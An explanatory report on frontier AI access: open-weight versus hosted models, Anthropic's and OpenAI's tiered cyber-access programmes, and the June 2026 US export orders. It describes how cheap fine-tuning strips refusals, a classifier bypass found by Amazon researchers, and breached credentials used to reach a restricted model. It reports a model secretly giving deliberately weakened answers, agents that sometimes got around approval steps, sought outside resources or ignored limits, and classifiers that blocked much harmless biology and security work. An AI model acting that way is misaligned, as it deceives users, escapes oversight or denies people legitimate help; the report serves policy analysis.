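# Restricted access to frontier AI models when open-weight models are unregulated

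## Hosted models, published weights and the argument about unequal rules

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and developers distribute them in two main ways. A hosted model stays on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and users reach it only through a service, such as a chat application or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model, run it and change it. Some developers of hosted models also practise tiered access, in which vetted users get a version of the model with fewer safeguards than other users get. Policymakers and researchers disagree about how much tiered access achieves while other developers publish the weights of capable models.

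A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. To answer a question, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, runs a very long calculation on them using the fixed weights, and turns the result back into text. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and the copy works as well as the original.

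Anyone who has a model's weights can also alter them, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the model further. Fine-tuning costs little compared with the original training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 in computing costs.

Running a large model costs more than altering a small one. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the graphics processors needed to run DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, cost at least $256,000, although users can rent them or run a much smaller model on a personal computer. Hardware costs therefore keep many people from modifying the largest models themselves. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document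 of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that one well-equipped team can strip the safeguards from a model and republish it for everyone else to use.

### What a host controls, and what survives publication

Every request to a hosted model passes through the host's systems, and nearly all of the host's safeguards depend on this. The table lists the main safeguards and what happens to each once the weights are public.

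| Lever | With a hosted model | After publication of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The host verifies users and decides what each may do | A developer can check people before a download, but has no hold on copies they pass on |
| Trained refusals | The model declines certain requests | They travel with the weights, and cheap fine-tuning removes them |
| Classifiers | A separate AI system inspects requests or answers and blocks or reroutes dangerous ones | A developer can publish a classifier too, and anyone running the model can leave it off |
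| Monitoring | The host sees use and can look for patterns of abuse | The developer sees nothing of private copies |
| Bans | The host closes an account | Nobody can ban the owner of a private copy |
| Patches | The host updates the model for all users at once | The developer can publish a repaired version, which users may ignore |
| Withdrawal | The host switches the model off | Websites can stop new downloads, and existing copies keep working |

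Some of these controls pass to other parties. Many people use an open-weight model through a third-party company that runs it for them and can monitor and ban its customers. The websites that distribute weights can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misusers, though a determined one will find a copy elsewhere. Licence terms still formally apply, but users may ignore them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) mentions the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were put to military uses that their licence expressly prohibited.

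Trained refusals remain when a model's weights are published, because they are part of the weights, but they are weak. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a recent DeepSeek model occasionally refused hacking tasks but complied after testers repeated the request a few times. Developers have tried to train refusals that resist tampering, but AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that a few dozen training examples can undo the current methods within minutes.

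The most durable measure is for developers to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never acquires the knowledge and a later user has little to reactivate. In joint research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, AISI found this more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. However, Tse and colleagues note that a user can still give the model the missing information at the time of use. Filtering may also remove useful abilities along with harmful ones. This drawback probably matters most for hacking, because attacking a program and repairing it require largely the same knowledge.

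The controls on hosted models can also be bypassed. Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model through the service, and Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which ten hostile training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, compromised the safety training of an OpenAI model this way. Toh and Jain argue that the provider of a hosted model can detect such an attack and revoke the result, while the publisher of an open-weight model can do neither.

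### From structured access to tiered access

Toby Shevlane (2022) named the hosted arrangement "structured access" and set out a theory of it. Until then, AI researchers had mostly debated which code and models to publish. Shevlane proposed also treating AI software as a tool that people can use without possessing it.

GPT-3 was an early example of a hosted language model. OpenAI ran it on its own computers and offered access through a programming interface. The company forbade certain applications, such as targeted political advertising, and could enforce its rules by monitoring use and cutting off offenders. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Shevlane connected this to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they are apparent. A host that discovers serious harm can still restrict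 or withdraw access.

Shevlane outlined tiered access from the start, suggesting special logins that would give researchers deeper access to a model than commercial customers have. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, later asked companies to plan this systematically, using a matrix of access types and user types, and to commit in advance to when they would grant or revoke each type of access.

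The practical case for access tiers is that many requests are dual-use. A software owner's security team and an attacker can send the same request to find flaws in the software, so a classifier that uses only the text must block both or allow both. Information about the person asking can distinguish them. Tiers therefore depend on hosting, because everyone who downloads published weights gets the same model.

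### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a six-step test for it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources; describes the risk that exists without open-weight models; describes the existing defences; looks for evidence of added risk; assesses how easily new defences could counter that risk; and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The team checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

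They worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because a fine-tuned open-weight model let non-experts do what had previously taken skill, and few defences existed. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws. That second judgement dates from February 2024 and was about models far weaker at hacking than today's, so it is more out of date than the test itself.

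This standard's weak point is its baseline. If each new model is allowed to be slightly riskier than the last one published, every release can pass while the total risk climbs, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this. The baseline matters for hosted models too. Judging a restriction by the same standard means asking what harm it prevents beyond the harm people could do anyway with an open-weight model, and much of the dispute over unequal rules depends on the answer.

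### The asymmetry argument

The argument against restricting only hosted models has three premises.

1. Safeguards and legal duties fall mainly on hosted models.
2. Open-weight models of similar ability escape them.
3. People who intend misuse can switch to those models, and so can legitimate users whom the safeguards frustrate.

Therefore restrictions on hosted models cost a great deal and prevent little.

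The first premise is largely true of technical safeguards, for the reasons in the table. Whether it is true of legal duties depends on the jurisdiction. In *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, Hess (2026) reported that the US government's voluntary review exempts open-weight models from American companies, whereas the European Union's code of practice covers openly licensed models that carry systemic risk.

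The second premise depends heavily on the word "similar". Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by some months (AISI measured four to seven for hacking in mid-2026), so the ability available without safeguards at any moment is roughly what the best hosted models had about half a year earlier.

There is plenty of evidence that users can switch to open-weight models, but their reasons are harder to establish. According to an article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. But these models are also much cheaper than their rivals, and traffic figures don't show whether customers switched to avoid safeguards or to save money. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S.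 alliance pitch* (2026) links switching to restrictions more directly, but its evidence is a forecast by the former US official Saif Khan that much of the world would lean towards Chinese open-weight models after American limits on access.

Gomes argues that when people lose access to a technology and have no supervised alternative, they move from channels that somebody can audit to channels that nobody can. He is arguing against restrictions on open-weight models, but the same reasoning applies to restrictions on hosted ones. The evidence comes from analogous cases. Smugglers moved at least $160 million of export-controlled AI chips in a matter of months, and 69 percent of organisations in one survey knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Neither figure concerns people who were refused by a hosted model and then caused harm with an open-weight one.

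The drawbacks of restricting access are easier to establish than the lack of benefit. Kembery and Reed list delayed safety research, valuable uses that never happen, and a more unequal distribution of power over AI. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard had already made unequal power central to his case against licensing the development of frontier models. He argued that people with a full model have enormous advantages over people confined to a "safe" service. He added that because weights are so easy to copy or steal, controls would fail to stop ruthless people while restricting everyone else, and that governments should regulate harmful uses instead. On this view, unequal rules are unfair as well as ineffective, because the burden falls on those who comply.

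### The counter-case

Defenders of restriction can grant most of this and still reject the conclusion. Open-weight models set a minimum level of threat whatever the hosts do, and removing the safeguards from every hosted model would not make open-weight models less dangerous. Open-weight models therefore need a policy of their own, and the lack of one is a poor reason to drop the rules for hosted models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* makes this argument and would require safety tests of all models, open-weight or hosted, as a condition of access to the US market. Tse and colleagues go further and would count a published model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because publication removes its outer safeguards and exposes it to every kind of attacker at once.

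Restricting access to frontier models has effects that open-weight models do not cancel. It denies misusers the strongest tools, because the strongest models have consistently been hosted ones. It also gives defenders who have the best hosted models time to act before similar abilities become available without the safeguards, which AISI calls "preparation time". Finally, it lets a developer wait to decide whether to publish a model's weights, a step that can't be reversed.

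The other side replies that time has value only if somebody uses it. A restriction that also shuts out the people who repair software wastes that time, so vetting users well matters as much as having access tiers. The value of a delay also depends on the attacker. A delay of several months gives real protection against an attacker who needs the newest abilities now, but little against one who can wait or for whom an older model is already good enough.

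### Where the two positions can be tested

Both positions assume that the restrictions on a hosted model work. If misusers can get past its classifiers with a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to withhold), or past its identity checks with a borrowed account, the restrictions burden honest users and prevent little misuse, even if no open-weight models exist. If the safeguards are instead so strict that defenders cannot work, that supports the premise about frustrated users.

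How much it helps to restrict a hosted model depends on the lag before an open-weight model matches its abilities, and on what defenders finish in that time. A short lag can be enough if repairs are quick, but defenders can also fail to use a long one.

**Can any rule reach open weights?** If none can, the inequality is permanent and the remaining choice is how much to restrict hosted models. Rules could bind a developer before release, for instance by requiring tests. After release, they could bind the businesses that others depend on to obtain or run a large model: download sites, cloud companies and, in the approach Gomes favours, the makers of chips with built-in verification. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Such rules would also have drawbacks.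 CEPA reports that nearly 200 startups have told the US administration that smaller developers who cannot afford frontier models rely on Chinese open-weight ones.

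## How Anthropic and OpenAI decide who gets which safeguards

The American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI both offer tiered access through trusted access programmes for vetted users, and both began with cybersecurity.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to Project Glasswing, a small group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software. On 9 June it released a successor in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Fable has been on general sale since then, except for an interruption in June when a US government order led Anthropic to suspend both models. Anthropic has updated the pair twice, most recently in November, and still offers Fable to the public while restricting access to Mythos.

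### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls "two configurations" of one underlying model, differ in their classifiers. Anthropic explained at the launch that Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. When a classifier detects one of these, the service tells the user and has Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, and its abilities are less dangerous.

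Anthropic drew these categories broadly. The cybersecurity classifiers cover the exploitation of software flaws and other stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance and movement through a network. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons, but Fable 5 rerouted most requests in both subjects. The company was concerned that well-resourced malicious actors might seek help with risky research, and that models had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models were better than specialized protein AI systems at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained its models for the task. This skill is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

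In Anthropic's early data, more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions never fell back to Opus, and in those sessions the model performed about as well as Mythos 5. That figure is an average over all users. A programmer building a website would rarely trigger a classifier, while a molecular biologist using Fable 5 for research in June would have triggered one with almost every question.

Each restricted version lifts only the safeguards relevant to its users' field. The Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards lifted but its biology safeguards still in place. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the cyber ones.

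Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic sent through other companies' cloud services. Some business customers had previously arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their traffic. The company wanted the records to catch attackers who split a harmful project into requests that look innocent one at a time, to find new jailbreaks, and to correct false positives (harmless requests that a classifier blocks). It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

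### One request at each tier

Suppose a security engineer wants Claude to search her company's software for flaws, write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) to prove that one of them is real, and try the exploit on the company's live servers.

After Fable 5 returned from its suspension, Anthropic published the four categories its cyber classifiers use. "Prohibited" requests, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. "High-risk dual use" covers work that security professionals do every day but that imitates an attack. "Low-risk dual use" covers work that tends towards defence, and "benign" covers routine tasks such as fixing a known flaw or reading security logs.

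The engineer's search for flaws could fall into either of the dual-use categories. Anthropic treats it as low-risk if other widely available models could find the same flaws, and as high-risk if they could not. This rule is based on marginal risk, so as open-weight models improve, more searches count as low-risk and Anthropic has less reason to block them. But the rule is hard to apply because nobody knows before a search how well hidden the flaws are. Fable 5 was meant to answer many low-risk requests, but Anthropic acknowledged that it still blocked a large fraction of them.

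Writing the exploit and attacking the live servers are both high-risk. The text of a request does not show who is asking or who authorised the work, so Fable 5 blocks both and Opus 4.8 replies instead. Opus 4.8 may also refuse the engineer, because it has some cyber safeguards of its own. It also lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

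If the engineer's employer is a Glasswing partner, she can send the same three requests to Mythos 5. It uses the same underlying model, but the cyber classifiers that stopped her before no longer block her.

Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers on the public tier to block some plainly harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a jailbreak that only slightly fools the classifier will usually get only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

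Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that everyone could now use the public model to look for software flaws. Anthropic still reroutes requests to write exploits, conduct penetration tests (authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences) or search for flaws in compiled programs. The engineer can therefore do the first part of her project without special permission but needs verification for the rest.

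### OpenAI's trusted access programme

OpenAI calls its programme Trusted Access for Cyber. On 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced a plan to extend the programme and released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant with fewer restrictions for vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities.

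OpenAI wanted to give access to many more people than Anthropic had admitted to Glasswing. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI was extending its programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. In its plan, OpenAI rejected unrestricted release, but it also rejected limiting advanced cyber abilities to a few selected organisations, arguing that attackers were already using AI. It proposed to reach smaller defenders through intermediaries such as security vendors, industry bodies and companies that manage security for others.

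OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels the programme had by May. Everyone gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders get the same model with classifiers that block fewer requests, which is enough for reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a fix works. A smaller group, at first defenders of critical infrastructure, can use GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing and similar work, with stronger verification and closer monitoring.

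OpenAI demonstrated the difference by testing the same requests at different access levels. It first asked for a working exploit for a publicly known flaw. At the default level, either the service flagged the chat and pointed to the verification programme, or the model declined and offered safer help, such as a tool to check whether a system runs the affected version. At the verified level, the model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to run it on. When then asked to use the exploit on a live website, the model at the verified level refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber complied. The request included no evidence that the user owned the website or had permission to attack it. Whether the model complied depended on the user's access level, and OpenAI relied on verification and monitoring to ensure that the target was legitimate.

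OpenAI's system differs from Anthropic's in two technical ways. At the default level, OpenAI refuses a risky request or answers a safer version of it, while Anthropic passes it to a weaker model. Also, Mythos 5 is Fable 5 with fewer classifiers, while OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber its own training, mainly to make it more permissive. OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5 and recommended the ordinary verified level for most security work.

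OpenAI still blocks verified users from using its models to steal passwords, deploy malware, hide inside a network or attack other people's systems. From 1 June 2026, individuals with access to the most permissive models also had to turn on an account setting that resists phishing (tricking people into giving away their login details). Organisations could instead attest that their own login systems resist phishing.

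Accounts differ on how much OpenAI tightened the scheme in its first weeks. AppSec Santa (2026), a website about application security, reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on 30 April. OpenAI had presented the model as one for vetted users from the start, so the change may have been smaller than this account suggests. OpenAI also gave the model to AISI and to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to test its abilities and safeguards. In May, the company said it expected to broaden access as it became better at verifying users, defining what each may do and detecting misuse.

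### Vetting organisations and verifying individuals

Anthropic began by choosing organisations, while OpenAI began by verifying large numbers of individuals as well as teams. The two systems have since become more alike. Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program in April, at first to relax the safeguards on its weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic promised in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* to add Mythos-class models, and in October it reorganised the programme into three tiers that include them. The table summarises the conditions in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

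| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
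| Main evidence | Proof of identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Also proof of a security programme or of professional testing experience | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Individual applicants, such as independent researchers or maintainers of open-source programs, show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. These checks confirm an applicant's identity and make permanent bans easier to enforce, but they reveal little about what the applicant intends to do. That may be why Anthropic allows individuals only into the lowest tier.

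An organisation can supply more evidence. A company's own attack-testing team can show a security certificate, name its leader and submit a redacted report of an earlier test. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation addresses whether the user has permission to attack the target, which an identity check does not, but Anthropic relies on the organisation's word.

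Vetting an organisation also means trusting it to supervise its staff. Anthropic requires background checks for the two higher tiers, and the organisation's administrators decide which employees get access. If an organisation exceeds its limit on users, all its workspaces lose access until it complies. The rules are looser in the lowest tier, where one successful application on the Team plan covers every user in the organisation, whether or not they do security work.

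A business could also pass its access on to unvetted customers. Anthropic therefore limits approval to a company's own systems unless the company applies separately for each service it sells. A security firm can get permission to use Claude on a client's behalf if the client sees only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers instruct the model directly.

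Strict evidence requirements favour established firms. A small testing company without recognised accreditation has to show at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Nationality has also been a barrier. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of American organisations could use it, although Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit others in the US and abroad. Even honest and competent defenders outside this group could not get the full model, which gives some support to the argument that restrictions on hosted models push legitimate users elsewhere.

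### How well the safeguards hold

The most serious kind of failure is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty that offered outsiders money for reporting weaknesses, and it reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. Outside organisations it asked to attack the safeguards did not find one for long hacking tasks either, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic later said that testing, including work by its own staff and the US government, had totalled thousands of hours without producing a universal jailbreak.

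AISI's early progress matters more than its brief mention suggests, because hours of testing are a poor measure of a safeguard's strength if one skilled team can get further in a short time than many other people do in a long one. A criminal group or a state can also keep trying after a test ends. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them require so much time and so many resources that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

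Other tests gave good results under narrower conditions. One outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The model complied with none of them. In separate hacking evaluations, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress, but nobody tried to evade the safeguards. In an internal test with repeated attempts at evasion, over 400 exchanges, some attempts succeeded on simple tasks, but Anthropic had seen none succeed on more complex and realistic ones.

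Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past the classifiers. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration code. This suggests that the bypass gave attackers very little beyond what was already freely available. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. It reported that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". This outside judgement is useful, though it was Anthropic that reported it.

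Anthropic has since worked with other companies in the Glasswing scheme to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can learn of it. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover the flaw at that time would have been severe, but it would score zero today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. After further outside testing of Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe category, which does not rule out less severe ones.

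Classifiers offer no protection against someone who gets into the restricted tier. Bloomberg News reported in April 2026 that several members of a private online chat group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, using information from an earlier data breach at another company. They did not need to jailbreak anything, because they had reached the version Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

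The incident exposes a weakness of tiered access itself. An account with fewer safeguards is worth more to a thief, and each additional organisation with such accounts is another possible way in. Anthropic now requires approved organisations to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). They must also replace their digital keys, which give software access to the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier will have to use phishing-resistant login and stop using long-lived keys. These measures make a stolen credential less useful, but they cannot stop an approved employee from misusing a valid one. Anthropic relies on monitoring to deal with such misuse, and it reserves the right to withdraw access at any time.

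### The cost to legitimate users

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers when it emerged that Fable 5 would send questions in some areas, including biological and chemical research and cybersecurity, to an older model. At the time of the launch, Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected to reroute fewer harmless requests over time.

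Anthropic gave a fuller defence in August, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Useful and harmful biology are hard to tell apart. A researcher may have to grow a pathogen to make a vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from the study of snake venom. People with bad intentions can therefore pass off a dangerous project as ordinary research. Because of this, the company blocked almost all biology at first and refined the classifier later. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

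The August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests. It mostly benefited students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Fable 5 continued to reroute requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design, by then to the newer Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists and drug developers still could not use it for their main work. When Anthropic offered scientists cheaper subscriptions, it said that those in biology and chemistry would have to use the Opus models until a programme for them opened. By then it had enrolled the first participants in that programme, which it developed with the US government.

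The cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. With Fable 5.1, users of Anthropic's coding tool saw about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session than before. Part of that drop came from permitting searches for flaws rather than from more accurate classifiers.

Verification can help users quickly. A writer at AppSec Santa said that Claude blocked a piece of their security research in the morning and Anthropic's programme approved them that afternoon. They had applied early, when the programme had a single level of access. By the autumn, high demand had pushed reviews for Red Team Access beyond their two-week target. Anthropic also warns approved users that they can still encounter refusals.

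Scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, give a rough idea of how much ability the safeguards withhold. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent, while Fable 5.1, which uses the same underlying model, scored 55.8 percent with its safeguards on. Opus 4.8 took over the tasks that triggered the cyber safeguards, so most of the gap probably comes from this rerouting. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, points out that such measurements become outdated quickly because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time.

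The strongest criticism was of a hidden safeguard. When someone asked Fable 5 for help building advanced AI, such as designing a system to train a large model, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling them. *Behold Mythos!*, also in The Batch, quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed the policy so that Fable 5 either refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and tells the user in both cases. The Batch's editors welcomed the division between Fable and Mythos as reasonable while security teams prepared, but still objected to this restriction. They compared it to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to build rival software. Unlike the cyber and biology safeguards, this restriction can protect Anthropic from competitors as well as the public from harm.

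Defenders blocked by Fable 5 could use other models. Anthropic's own comparison after the Amazon report showed that an open-weight model could do the defensive work that Fable 5's safeguards had been designed to block in that case. Several hosted models could do it too, and the comparison did not measure how many people switched. The safety margin is hardest to justify for searches that a free model can perform, because blocking them inconveniences defenders and barely hinders attackers, although it may make more serious jailbreaks harder. Allowing such searches in Fable 5.1 removed much of this inconvenience.

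Data retention caused a different problem, because some companies cannot let an outside business store sensitive material. Anthropic responded by developing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers. The records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, automated checks look for misuse, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without data retention. The system protects privacy but weakens outside supervision, since a customer may be slower than Anthropic to report the customer's employees.

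By November 2026, more of the people obstructed by the safeguards had a way to avoid them. Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it had expanded its cybersecurity and life sciences programmes and cut the price of the models by a fifth. The basic design did not change. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Mythos 5.2 differs from Fable 5.2 only in having more permissive safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity.

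### Misconduct by the model itself

Vetting users addresses the risk that they will misuse a model, but it does not protect against harm the model can do without being asked. AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they may exceed their instructions when a task is difficult or impossible to complete by permitted means.

Anthropic tests its models for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users, before each release. It rated the level of this behaviour in Mythos 5 as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's measures. It was less likely to seek resources outside its test environment when given an impossible task, to ignore explicit limits, or to excuse its actions by deciding that the situation was only a simulation. But it could still sometimes get around the approval steps meant to stop an agent from acting without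 permission. Anthropic also acknowledged that its automated tests gave it less insight into very long tasks and groups of agents working together, where people are least likely to notice a problem.

Tiered access may increase this risk in one respect. The classifiers on Fable inspect the model's output as well as the user's request, so they could interrupt a hacking step that the user had not requested. A vetted security team works with those classifiers relaxed, and it often gives the model access to real systems and the tools to attack them. The remaining protection comes from the model's training, from monitoring and from the team's own precautions. Anthropic requires organisations in the two higher tiers to control outbound network traffic, which could help contain an agent that strays from its task if the organisation has set up the controls correctly.

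## The June 2026 US orders restricting Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the US government began deciding who could use the newest American models. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Two weeks later, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers.

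### The letter of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the licence requirement in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg News saw a copy, and News Times (2026) carried its report. Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before exporting the models and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. The requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's employees, but not lawful permanent residents. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on a Friday, and Anthropic announced the shutdown that night. Its other models stayed available.

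According to a Reuters report in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick warned in the letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models. He did not describe the evidence for this risk. An official was more specific in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps within a few weeks. The other company was Amazon, whose researchers had found the way past Fable 5's classifiers.

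The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. The same official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment. Both accounts could be true if officials approved the release, then changed their minds after seeing Amazon's findings.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic argued that if officials withdrew every model with a weakness of this kind, no developer could release a new frontier model. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out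 in law. Amodei had made a similar proposal earlier that month.

### The return of the models

Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic could provide Mythos 5, without a licence, to organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could use it too. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

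Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes sense if officials cared most about who used the model, because the annex named a limited set of organisations, while anybody could sign up for Fable 5.

On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained its new classifier and promised to give government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, notify officials of serious jailbreaks, and supply staff and computing power for joint research.

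Mythos 5 remained under tighter control. Anthropic restored it to some American organisations and was still negotiating with the government over access for the other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

### Government-approved customer lists

OpenAI received a request rather than a licence order. It had shown officials its plans for the GPT-5.6 family (Sol and two cheaper models) before the launch on 26 June. OpenAI said it was starting with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". According to The Next Web (2026), Bloomberg described closer control, with the government approving access customer by customer. OpenAI agreed to this as a temporary step but said it should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders, businesses and foreign partners who need them.

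CAISI evaluated the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July with the administration's approval. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in the decision.

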